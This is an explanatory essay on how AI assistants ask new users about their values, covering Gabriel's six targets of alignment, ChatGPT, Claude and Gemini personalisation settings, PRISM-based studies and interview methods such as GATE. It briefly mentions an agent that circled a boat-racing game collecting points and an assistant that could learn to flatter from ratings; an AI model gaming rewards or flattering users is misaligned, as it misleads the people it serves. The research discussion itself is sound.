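# Asking new users for their values: how it is done, how far the answers can be trusted, and what happens to people who cannot answer

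## What an assistant asks a new user, and why

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini serve a very large number of people who want different things. Some users like an argument, for example, while others want only the answer. Researchers use the term personalised alignment for fitting an AI system's behaviour to an individual user's values, within limits that hold for everyone. The most direct way to attempt this is to ask the user. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to express their values or preferences, whether it uses a form, a blank box, examples or an interview. A company can ask during onboarding, the first steps before ordinary use begins, or later.

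Suppose Ines opens an account with an assistant and, before her first conversation, sees a question about whether it should contradict her when she seems to be wrong. She types "Tell me when I'm wrong". The company now has to use that one sentence to decide how the assistant should behave in conversations about her tax return, her sister, her back pain and her politics, and it isn't obvious what the sentence means in each.

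### One sentence, six readings

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), written at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Later writers on the subject often return to this list. Ines's sentence could be read as any of the six.

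Taken as an instruction, Ines's request to be corrected covers every error. When she mentions in passing that her grandmother died in 2018, having said 2019 the week before, the assistant corrects the date. Gabriel worries that an AI will follow instructions this literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and when researchers trained an AI agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

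Ines's expressed intention is what she meant by her words, and presumably she meant errors that matter. But her sentence doesn't list what matters to her. Gabriel points out that to follow someone's intention, a system may need to understand their preferences and values well, so following intentions instead of instructions doesn't remove the harder question.

A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as a short answer over a long one, or a blunt correction over a hint. Ines typed a stated preference, which is what she says she wants. A revealed preference is what her choices or ratings suggest she wants. Suppose that over two months she gives a thumbs-down to most of the replies that contradict her. Her ratings could mean that she merely likes the idea of being corrected, that the tone annoyed her, or that the assistant was wrong on those occasions. Gabriel calls this problem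 "degeneracy", a term taken from the computer scientists Ng and Russell. It means that many different reward functions (numerical descriptions of what someone is after) make the same observed behaviour optimal.

Ines is not the only person whose actions differ from her stated values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces the literature on this gap back to the 1930s, and notes that people may act against their values because their circumstances constrain them or because they are trading one value off against another. Li also cites a study of two decision experiments in which roughly half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow. So neither Ines's sentence nor her ratings can be treated as the authoritative record of her values.

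An informed preference is what a user would want if she were rational and knew the relevant facts, such as how often the assistant's corrections are wrong. Nobody can observe this directly, so anyone who relies on it has to adjust what she said or did, and she might fairly ask who chose the adjustment. Her interests, by contrast, are what is good for her, whether she wants it or not. An assistant that served her interests would speak up about a dangerous dose of painkillers even if she had typed "never contradict me".

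That leaves values. Under Gabriel's definition, the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. An assistant with one user can use a plainer definition, in which a value is something a person thinks is worth caring about across many situations, such as honesty or loyalty. If Ines's sentence expresses honesty as a value, it applies beyond the question on the screen, for example to whether the assistant should help her write a glowing reference for a colleague she thinks poorly of. It has no bearing on the reference if she expressed only a preference for direct feedback on her own work.

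In most conversations these readings lead to roughly the same reply, so developers can go a long time without choosing between them. Gabriel favours principles that combine some direction from the user with objective constraints.

Whichever reading the company adopts, it needs to store the result in a value profile, the record of a user's values and preferences on which an assistant acts. On the first day Ines's profile has one line, and without the question it would be empty. The problem of serving a new user about whom nothing is yet known is called the cold start problem. If she had skipped the question or typed "don't know", the company would have recorded a non-response, an answer with no usable information, and she would have received the default, the behaviour a user gets without choosing anything. The default is no more neutral than the alternatives, because the company has to decide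 whether the assistant will contradict her if she doesn't.

### What the assistants let people set in late 2026

ChatGPT's sign-up screens have included a question about what brings the person there, with a few uses to choose from, such as school or work. Anything closer to Ines's question comes later, in the settings, where the companies mostly provide an empty text box.

In ChatGPT, the box is called custom instructions. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) says it is for what the system should know about the user and how the user would like it to respond. The box is available on every plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, it holds 1,500 characters for people on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 for most others, and users can change or delete the text at any time. Ines could use the same box to write that she cares more about honesty than comfort and that she hates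 bullet points. When the feature was new, OpenAI offered sample questions. Tech.co's *ChatGPT Can Now Remember You, for Tailored Responses* mentions one about how formal the replies should be and another about whether ChatGPT should have opinions or stay neutral. The second comes close to a question about values. The most direct invitation to name one's values is in a tutorial by an outside firm, Guideflow's *How to tell ChatGPT about your interests and values*, which tells users to enter preferences, interests or values in a field called "More about you". The tutorial is weaker evidence than a help page from OpenAI would be.

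Anthropic provides a similar box for Claude. *Understanding Claude's personalization features* suggests filling it with preferred methods, terms the user often uses, typical scenarios and general instructions about communication. Anthropic separates this guidance from "styles", which affect only how Claude formats and delivers a reply, and which users can create from a sample of their own writing or from a description. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini users can also type in whatever they want the system to keep. Users can enter a value in any of these boxes if they think to.

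The menus are narrower. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that in December 2025 OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, all of which affect only style. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates them all with a request for job-interview tips. The warmer reply opens with encouragement, while the cooler one goes straight to company research and practice answers.

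ChatGPT's personality presets are harder to classify, because OpenAI presents them as differences of style and tone, but its sample replies differ in more than tone. Users can choose the default or one of six alternatives (Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical), and OpenAI says the choice doesn't change the system's abilities or safety rules. It describes Candid as giving honest feedback and a clear account of risks and gaps, which makes it the closest option to the answer Ines gave. In one sample, someone has had no response to a message for an hour and wonders whether they are overthinking it. Candid begins with "Probably, yeah", while Default first reassures them that such worries are normal. Asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, Default begins with "Technically… maybe" and Candid with "not really". A user who picks a style is therefore also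 partly deciding how readily ChatGPT tells people they are mistaken, which is a question about honesty and kindness.

As these settings multiplied, the companies also came to rely less on what users deliberately tell them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the history for ChatGPT. Memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the system wrote during conversations, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, the "dreaming" of the title, that assembles a picture of the user from past chats. A more capable version followed on June 4, 2026. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's complaint that the old notes went stale, relied on users to update them, and could contradict one another. For example, one note might record that the user was training for a marathon while another recorded a sprained ankle.

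The other two assistants have done the same. Claude now saves topics during the conversation, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* stresses that users no longer have to say "remember this". This memory is on by default for individual plans. Google also turned on Gemini's use of past chats by default, and 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that the feature had begun to reach free users everywhere except Europe. Google does ask users to opt in before Gemini draws on their Gmail, Photos, YouTube or Search data.

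This process mostly collects preferences rather than values. OpenAI describes three forms that a preference can take in memory: an instruction about replies, a personal preference or constraint such as being vegetarian, and an implicit preference, such as the wish for local suggestions that follows from living near San Francisco. "Vegetarian" is enough to pick a recipe, but not to tell whether the user avoids meat for the animals' sake, for her religion or for her cholesterol, which would matter if she asked for advice about leather shoes. In Claude's case the gap is deliberate. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists religious beliefs, politics and health among the subjects that Claude does not store unless the user turns on a separate setting. This is a sensible protection, but it keeps much of what people would name as their values out of the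 profile until they opt in.

### For and against asking at the start

The simplest argument for asking early is that a new user has no record of choices from which to infer revealed preferences. Even after a year, some choices will be missing from the record. Gabriel notes that behaviour is informative only about situations people actually encounter, so it is hard to model what they would want in rare ones, such as emergencies, which may matter most morally. An assistant can at least ask about such situations before they happen.

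Behaviour can mislead even when there is plenty of it. People have preferences that harm them, and they have what philosophers call adaptive preferences, where someone has learned to want little because little was available. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats both objections and adds the example of a person who clicks on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects anything they value. An assistant that learned only from Ines's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might learn to flatter her.

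Another reason to ask is consent. Ines wrote about her sister to get advice. If the company infers from those messages that she puts loyalty above candour, and has the assistant act on it, she has acquired a value profile without agreeing to one. A question lets her refuse, and if she answers, she can later reread and change what she typed. Users have a harder time checking inferred memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary users can inspect may leave out details, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. When OpenAI first let ChatGPT draw on all past chats, the software developer Simon Willison objected in a post titled *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). OpenAI has itself argued for deliberate choice, writing in *The power of personalized AI* (2025) that users should be able to tell ChatGPT what traits to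 have and what rules to follow, within its usage policies, and that two people's versions may differ greatly by design.

The main argument against asking at sign-up is that Ines doesn't yet know what she is being asked about. She has never had this assistant contradict her, so she can't say how often it will be right, or how being contradicted will feel at eleven at night when she is halfway through a difficult email. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, observes that intentions are typically partial, in that people settle the outline and fill in the rest when they need to. He was writing about fast-moving AI systems that run ahead of their instructions, but the point also applies to a sign-up screen, which asks people to fill in the rest before they need to. Ines may well answer anyway, but her answer could be a constructed preference, one she formed while being asked, and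 the profile will store it in the same way as a conviction she has held for twenty years.

Early answers also go out of date. OpenAI's trouble with stale notes is a limited warning, since its examples are trips and injuries, and a person's regard for honesty presumably lasts longer than those. The more immediate doubt is whether Ines would give the same answer next week. Researchers measure this as response stability, which is how often a person gives their most frequent answer when the same question is repeated. Every question also delays a new user from doing what she came to do, which is a reason to ask few of them even if the answers were perfect.

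These considerations carry different weight for different questions. The company must ask Ines whether it may build a profile of her beliefs before it infers them, or she hasn't consented. It can wait to ask whether the assistant should contradict her until the first real disagreement, when she has an example in front of her, provided that the default until then is tolerable. Rare and serious cases are harder. The company has the strongest reason to ask about them in advance, because it can't learn from her behaviour and may have no time to ask when one arises. But Ines also knows least about these cases, so her first-day answers about them deserve the least trust.

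## Deciding what to ask about

The question on Ines's sign-up screen was about one specific behaviour, whether the assistant should contradict her. The company could have asked a much broader question, such as what she cares about in life, or one in between, such as how much accuracy matters to her. A broad answer is relevant to many conversations, but the company has to work out what it implies in each of them, whereas a narrow answer is easy to act on but covers very little. Since Ines will answer only a few questions, the company has to decide which kind to ask.

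### Life values

Several groups of AI researchers who wanted a general picture of a person's values have used the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes values as goals that people everywhere need to stay alive, get along with one another and keep their groups going. Schwartz arranges these values in a circle. A person can pursue neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, with the same action, while values on opposite sides conflict. Benevolence, which is concern for the people one is close to, conflicts with achievement, or personal success, when someone works through a sister's birthday, for example. Schwartz first divided the circle into ten values and later into 19, because people turned out to distinguish about that many.

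Schwartz's questionnaire for the 19 values consists of 57 one-sentence descriptions of a person, three for each value. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents mark how similar they are to each person on a six-point scale, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In an older questionnaire they rated abstract words such as "equality" and "wealth", which assumes that they have already put their values into words. Schwartz argues that people who have never done so can still recognise themselves in a description. New users of an assistant presumably include many such people.

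*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) turned 959 Americans' answers to the 57 items into 19 numbers per person, one for each value, that a language model could use. Each number is the average of the person's three ratings for that value, adjusted for their average across all the items, since some people say "like me" to nearly everything. In an invented example, Ines averages 5.7 on the items about caring for others and 4.5 across the whole questionnaire. Her 5.7 matters because it is above her overall average, and it would mean much less from someone who averages 5.6 overall.

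An assistant could use these numbers when Ines asks for advice and two of her values conflict. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment on such cases with 121 participants, who filled in a 21-item version of the questionnaire. The researchers prepared dilemmas in which two opposed values favour different options. They wrote four replies to each dilemma, pairing each option with reasons that appeal to one value or the other. A profile could therefore affect both what the assistant recommends to Ines and which reasons it gives her. Choosing the reasons needs more care, because the assistant could use reasons that appeal to her to support a recommendation that doesn't suit her.

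The company can infer much less from Ines's life values about how the assistant should treat her. One of the 19 values is "face", which Schwartz defines in terms of maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation. If Ines scores high on face, she might hate to be corrected, or she might equally want the assistant to catch every mistake before her manager sees it, so the company would still have to ask her which.

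The questionnaire also takes time. According to Schwartz, 90 per cent of respondents finish it in four to eight minutes, which is reasonable for a study but long for someone who wants help with an email. The 21-item version takes two to five minutes but is less reliable. Its average internal consistency (how closely answers to items about the same value agree, with a maximum of 1) is 0.57, against 0.77 for the same ten broad values on the long version. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* offers versions with 10 and 20 items. The long version has also worked outside rich English-speaking countries. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of the groups.

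### Qualities of an answer

The company could ask Ines what she wants its answers to be like, rather than asking about her. The PRISM dataset is the largest public record of how people respond to such questions and what they then do. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through a website for paid online tasks, and collected the data in November and December 2023. As in onboarding, participants said what they wanted before they talked to any of the models in the study.

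Participants first used sliders to rate statements from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". One statement read "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Others covered whether responses should be safe, creative, well written, helpful, open to several viewpoints, and in line with the participant's own values. The software stored each rating as a number from 0 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. Participants also wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should always behave, and a short description of their own values and principles.

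Participants then held up to about six conversations, some on any subject they liked, some on a subject that mattered to them, and some on a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model whose answer was rated highest. Afterwards, the participant rated that answer on the qualities from the survey, said how much each quality had mattered in choosing it, and wrote feedback in their own words.

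If Ines moved the "safe" slider far to the right and the "creative" slider to the left, an assistant could prefer the more cautious of two drafts. A company with several models could send her to the one with the best record on the qualities she ranked highest. But many people want all of these qualities. Helpfulness averaged about 90 out of 100 and factuality about 89, so a company learns little about Ines by finding out that she wants factual answers. The slider about reflecting one's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides, so it distinguishes people much better. Thirty-seven participants gave all seven qualities the same score, which is effectively a non-response.

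Kirk and colleagues found that participants' slider ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. They suggested that the conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain this, but left the question open.

### What people went on to reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an October working paper by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), uses PRISM data to compare the sliders with the ratings. The sample has 1,396 people, 7,978 conversations and 29,347 rated opening answers. Answers were compared only within a conversation, where the same person rated replies to the same message, so differences in how generously participants rated didn't affect the comparison.

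They first estimated how many rating points each measurable feature of an answer was worth, which they call its weight. Length had the largest weight, although the survey had not mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher out of 100, other features being equal. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, while phrases that refused or began "as an AI" subtracted 2.14.

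The next step was to let each weight depend on the person. The weight becomes β + γS, where β is the average weight of a feature, S is how highly the person ranked the matching quality compared with the other qualities, and γ is the extra weight that goes with a higher ranking. If people reward what they say they want, γ should be positive. Estimating γ requires a number for how factual or how safe each answer was, and Chen and colleagues tried three ways of getting one.

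The simplest measure is a text proxy, a feature that a program can count. The proxy for "factual and informative" was the count of numbers and capitalised words, and the proxy for "safe" was the count of phrases such as "be careful" and "seek professional help".

A lens composite combines all twelve measured features, weighting each according to how strongly it was associated with participants' own judgements that an answer was, say, factual. The name refers to the "lens model" in psychology, in which people use cues they can observe to infer qualities they can't.

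The remaining measure is based on which model wrote the answer, not on the answer's text. For each model, Chen and colleagues averaged how factual, safe or creative other participants had found its winning answers. This "aggregate attribute profile" is in effect the model's reputation, although participants never saw it. To avoid circularity, they calculated the profiles from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also removed the part of each judgement that the judge's own priorities predicted, in case people who care about safety tend to see it in every answer.

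The results differed by measure. With text proxies, γ averaged 0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero. With all three measures in the model, the averages were 0.00 for text proxies, 0.33 for lens composites and 0.85 for reputations. The difference between reputations and text proxies held up in the paper's checks, but lens composites did not differ clearly from either. The table gives the results for each quality from this combined model.

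| Quality in the survey | Average importance (0–100) | Text proxy | γ with text proxy | γ with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | closeness in meaning to the user's message | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | numbers and capitalised words | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | no cut-off endings or repetition | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Safe | 80.5 | phrases of caution | 0.32 | 0.88 |
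| Several viewpoints | 76.0 | phrases such as "on the other hand" | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | variety of vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | closeness to the user's self-description | 0.10 | 0.17 |

So participants who ranked safety highly gave higher ratings to models that other people found safe, but they gave no detectable extra credit for cautious phrases. Reputations appear to do more than separate good models from bad ones, even though a model that people found factual was usually one they also found helpful. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality, the average γ fell to −0.06, from 0.93 with reputations alone in the statistical model.

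The bottom row is discouraging for anyone who hopes to personalise an assistant by its users' values, because its γ of 0.17 is well within the margin of error. This may be because a model's reputation for "reflecting my values" depends on whether it reflected other people's values, which doesn't help a participant who disagrees with them. Nobody has yet shown a use for this slider, although it separates users best.

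### Asking about behaviour

PRISM had no slider for length, so Chen and colleagues looked for requests in the feedback that participants wrote after their conversations. Their program found that 7 per cent of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 per cent for longer or more detailed ones. Participants whose other conversations contained more requests for brevity gave length less weight in their ratings, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in the balance of their requests. The relation also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. The relative rankings from the sliders did not predict how much weight a person gave to length.

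This is the best evidence that a company can learn something from a concrete question that it can't learn from the abstract ones. A concrete question might be "Would you like my answers to be shorter?" An assistant could act on the reply at once, and the user could see whether it had. But the effect is modest, since the average weight is 5.56 and someone one standard deviation towards brevity would still reward longer answers by nearly 5 points. The program also found only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have found, and roughly a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms.

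The gap is larger for Ines, because the study did not measure disagreement at all and only 3 per cent of participants complained about refusals, too few to analyse. The idea that people can also say in advance how they want to be contradicted is extrapolated from the findings on length. That is risky, because being told you are wrong is unpleasant in a way that reading an extra paragraph is not. Participants had also read some answers before they asked for shorter ones, so a company that wants equally good information might do better to ask Ines about length after her third answer than before her first.

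Chen and colleagues then tested whether any of this helps predict what a particular person will prefer. For each of the 1,309 participants with at least four conversations, they set one conversation aside and tried to predict which of two answers in it the person had rated higher. A model that used only the average weights, with no information about the individual, was right for 65.8 per cent of pairs. Adding what the person had written about length and formatting after their other conversations, later ones included, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770. With only the earlier conversations, which are all a real assistant would have, the gain could not be distinguished from zero. A record of which models the person tended to like did equally well, though with a margin of error that included zero. No other personal information did better, and some made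 the predictions worse. Adding the sliders in combination with text features lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, and adding demographics and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55. Switching to a more flexible model that also used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

On these figures, a company with a fixed budget should first find out what nearly everybody likes. PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the same participants two years later, also found only marginal gains from training on an individual's data. However, the test covers choices between existing answers. If Ines asks for two-sentence replies, her assistant can write them. That changes what she gets, even if knowing her request would barely help anyone guess how she ranks four short paragraphs by four different models.

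### Why priorities and ratings come apart

Poor self-knowledge doesn't seem to fully explain why people say they want one thing and reward another. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about what drives their judgements, and someone who says "factual" while rewarding length looks like a good example. But if that were the whole explanation, the sliders should have failed under every measure, and they did predict the ratings of models with the right reputation.

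Chen and colleagues find mismatched measurement a more convincing explanation, because most of the text proxies poorly matched the qualities people perceived. Participants did not find an answer noticeably more factual when it had more numbers and names, or safer when it had more warnings, but they did find longer answers more factual. A participant who says she wants facts and then prefers the longer answer may therefore be consistent, since the longer answer seems to her to contain more facts. An assistant that learned from her ratings would learn to write long answers, which isn't what she asked for.

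This explanation has a weakness, which they acknowledge. A reputation averages many people's judgements, so it contains far less noise than a count of capital letters in a single answer and could predict better for that reason alone. The middling result for the lens composites does little to settle the matter. The composites should be a good test because they describe single answers in terms closer to what people perceive, but they predicted those perceptions very weakly.

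Preferences also depend on the conversation. Length was worth 1.68 points more when the subject was controversial than in open conversation, and it was also worth more when the participant had written a long message. Refusals lost fewer points on controversial subjects. The same person's taste for length varied between conversations about as much as average tastes varied between people. People do seem to have stable differences in taste, especially for length, but half a dozen conversations are too few to find them. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of his or her conversations, the average correlation between the two sets was only 0.02. Their simulations showed that a result like this is expected from so little data even if the differences are real. Learning Ines's tastes from her ratings will take far more data than her first week provides.

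It is hard to say how far any of this applies to an assistant in late 2026. The models date from 2023, and Kirk and colleagues told them to keep answers to 50 words so that length wouldn't dominate the ratings. We can't infer from a preference for 70 words over 40 whether someone wants 900 words or 600. About 13 per cent of the answers stopped mid-sentence, though Chen and colleagues adjusted for that. The participants were paid, had no stake in the answers, and set the sliders only once. Chen and colleagues planned the test of text proxies before looking at the outcomes. They added the comparison of the three measures and the analysis of length requests later, and they label both as exploratory.

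### What people ask for in their own words

A slider only measures how people feel about the qualities somebody thought to list. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (June 2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read what all 1,500 PRISM participants had written about how an AI system should behave, in answers averaging 40 words. One researcher sorted the answers using a list of values based partly on Schwartz's theory. A second coder repeated the work on a tenth of them and agreed with her only moderately, so the paper's percentages are approximate.

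Participants asked for truthfulness most often (49 per cent), followed by warmth and kindness (23 per cent), usefulness and politeness (22 per cent each), and protection from harm (21 per cent). Nobody asked an AI system for forgiveness, inner harmony or self-respect, though many people care about these in their own lives. This is another reason to separate questions about life values from questions about the assistant. For example, someone who values tradition may want advice that takes her traditions seriously without wanting the chatbot itself to be traditional.

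No participant asked for less truth, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources and expert consensus. Others wanted every side of a question so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. No single reply to a question such as whether a vaccine is safe could satisfy all of them. They would all set a truthfulness slider to the maximum, so it would be more useful to ask what the assistant should do when experts agree and a vocal minority does not.

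Other subjects divided people. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether an AI system should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. One participant wanted to feel that they were talking to a real person, and another found the idea "very creepy". Of the 11 per cent who mentioned limits on what the system will discuss, 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent against. Eighteen per cent of all participants objected to a system that is biased or tries to influence its users. A company learns most from questions where people disagree and where it can do something different for each side. Whether the system should sound human is therefore a good question to ask. Limits on dangerous content divide people too, but the company may not be free to let each user set them.

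These figures understate how many people hold each view. Participants wrote a few sentences about what came to mind, and they may have left out what they took for granted. The researchers also chose not to code detailed wishes, such as those about brevity, so their percentages can't be compared with the requests about length.

They also checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations for accuracy. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a company can't rely on ratings for truthfulness. People can reward accuracy only when they notice it, and those two users hadn't. If Ines says she wants the truth but seems to favour confident mistakes in her ratings, the company has good reason to believe what she said.

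Many participants attached conditions to their wishes. They wrote that the system should not sound human unless asked to, or should avoid abusive language unless the user expressly wanted it, and some added things it must never do. The instructions probably encouraged this by inviting them to distinguish professional help from storytelling. Still, their responses suggest that Ines could answer a better question than the one she got. The company might ask what the assistant should do when it thinks she has a fact wrong, and let her choose whether to hear about it every time, only when it affects what she is working on, or only when she asks. It could ask separately about her opinions, since she may well want something else there.

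## Choosing a way to ask

A company that wants to know when its assistant should correct Ines can ask her in at least four ways. It can list three options on the sign-up screen and let her tick one. It can ask her to write a paragraph about how she likes to be corrected. It can show her replies in which an assistant contradicts someone and ask which she would have wanted. Or it can have a language model interview her. These methods differ in how much work they require of her, what they reveal about her preferences, and how they go wrong.

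### Forms, paragraphs and examples

Ticking a box takes Ines a few seconds. Because every user answers the same question, the company can compare users and turn their answers into numbers without interpreting anyone's prose. This helps because even trained annotators agree only moderately about which values a text expresses, as *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* points out. The numbers can also guide a language model directly. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system trained to condense a person's survey answers into a numerical summary of their values, which then steers the model's internal computation. On three datasets, this worked at least as well as pasting the same answers into the model's instructions.

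Like the PRISM sliders, a form covers only what its designers thought to list, and it can also hide differences between people who give the same answer. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) imagine three people who mark the same point on a scale about restricting immigration. One has had trouble finding a flat and is worried about housing. Another speaks warmly of his immigrant colleagues and has worked out his own distinction between sustainable and excessive immigration. The third has absorbed her family's view and can offer few reasons for it. Two users might likewise both want corrections "only when it affects what I am working on", one because she hates interruptions and the other because she is afraid of embarrassing herself in front of a client. Only the second would want the assistant to mention a harmless but comical typo.

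Writing a paragraph, as in ChatGPT's custom instructions, lets Ines raise things that no designer listed, but she has to think of every relevant situation without help. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had people describe their preferences in writing for up to five minutes and then judge a set of concrete cases. People rated how well their descriptions covered their preferences, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after this test. The average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 among people who had described which articles they like to read, and from 5.4 to 4.8 among those who had described when it is right to steal bread. The questions before and after the test were worded differently, so overconfidence may not explain the whole drop, but some writers did contradict themselves. One wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and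 then accepted one that ended in .edu.

Judging examples is easier. Ines may recognise a tone she can't stand even if she could never have described it. But her reaction, like a thumbs-down, comes without a reason. Li and colleagues note that a few tennis articles a reader has liked don't show whether she would also enjoy satire about tennis. The company also needs a stock of suitable examples, and Ines needs the patience to get through the important ones.

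### Letting a language model ask

Li and colleagues compared existing methods by whether the questions adapt to earlier answers and whether users can answer freely. Users who write a paragraph can answer freely but get no follow-up questions. In active learning, an older technique, a program chooses each new example based on earlier answers, but users can only label it. Li and colleagues wanted both free answers and adaptive questions, so they had a language model question the users. They called this generative active task elicitation, or GATE.

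A good method learns a lot from users without wearing them out. Li and colleagues express this as a quantity to minimise, on average, across users:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the specification, meaning everything the user has typed or labelled, and C(s) is the effort that took, measured for example in words. The user's judgements are f, and f̂(s) is the predictions of a model given s. A is the average gap between the judgements and the predictions. Li and colleagues call this term alignment, although a lower number is better. The weights α and β set how much the user's effort counts relative to the model's mistakes.

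Suppose the company scores each way of asking by adding 1 point for every minute of Ines's time and half a point for every percentage point of wrong predictions, with lower scores being better. The numbers here are invented. A five-minute interview that leaves 20 per cent of predictions wrong scores 5 + 10 = 15. A one-minute form that leaves 26 per cent wrong scores 1 + 13 = 14, so the form is slightly better. If wrong predictions count double because she will use the assistant every day, the interview scores 25 and the form 27. The company still has to choose the weights. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by giving everyone the same five minutes and comparing the predictions.

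They tried three types of question, illustrated here with their transcripts about stealing bread. In the first, the model invents a borderline case for the user to judge, such as taking a loaf from a large corporation to feed one's family. The participant had no problem with that, but added that stealing to get back at the corporation would be wrong. In the second, the model asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether stealing is acceptable if you can afford the bread but the shop is closed. A participant said no, because you would damage the shop. In the third, the model asks a broader, open-ended question. When it asked how extreme hunger or poverty affects the ethics of the theft, a participant replied that stealing is wrong but that stealing bread to survive is not immoral.

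The experiment had 388 participants, most of them recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Between 19 and 31 people used each method on each subject. GPT-4 asked the questions. Participants then judged new cases themselves, and GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much, and how quickly, this score improved on the one GPT-4 got before it had any information about the person. Participants disagreed about many of the cases, so information about each person could improve the estimates.

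For articles, all three types of question gave significantly better predictions than no information. They also beat having people label articles, whether the program chose those articles at random or for variety. Open-ended questions did best. For email addresses, only the invented borderline cases were significantly better than no information, and the paragraphs users wrote made predictions slightly worse.

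Bread was the subject closest to a question about values, and here too all three types of question led to significantly better predictions than no information. But with about 30 people per method, Li and colleagues couldn't show that any of them was better than asking for a paragraph. On another measure, which ignored how confident the predictions were, the gains over no information were smaller and noisier on every subject. The case for interviewing people about their values therefore rested partly on comfort. Participants generally found the interactive methods no more demanding than writing, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no.

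These results are three years old and come from a version of GPT-4 that is now outdated. Researchers have since tried to make models ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a questioner that starts with broad matters, such as a film's genre and decade, and ends with details such as its special effects. *TO-GATE* (2025) reports the best results so far on standard tests of elicitation, after training that penalised unhelpful questions. But it used conversations that GPT-4 generated, with a model playing the user. Li and colleagues found that simulated users predicted the results with real people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. Progress on such tests is therefore weak evidence that models have become better at asking people about their values.

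*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes a more demanding test with real people. A language model interviewed 46 people for an hour each, and the researchers checked whether the interviews revealed how each person would decide 25 value-laden dilemmas. According to the subtitle, interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". An hour's conversation may show what sort of person Ines is without showing what she would do. This is compatible with GATE, where the interview and the test covered the same narrow subject. Five minutes of questions about when Ines wants to be contradicted may be more useful to the company than an hour about her life.

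It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from adapting the questions. The same paper lists an earlier study in which an AI interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, but that study had no fixed set of questions for comparison. A marketing study did include a fixed questionnaire, but the questionnaire had no follow-ups, so any difference could come from asking more questions.

### From a slogan to a values card

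GATE leaves the company with a transcript, and Ines is unlikely to want to reread it whenever she wonders why the assistant corrected her. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation, which produces a shorter record. GPT-4 interviews each participant and writes a values card with a title, a brief summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser in a given context. These judgements connect the cards into a "moral graph", intended for training one model that serves everybody. A personal assistant could use the cards without the graph.

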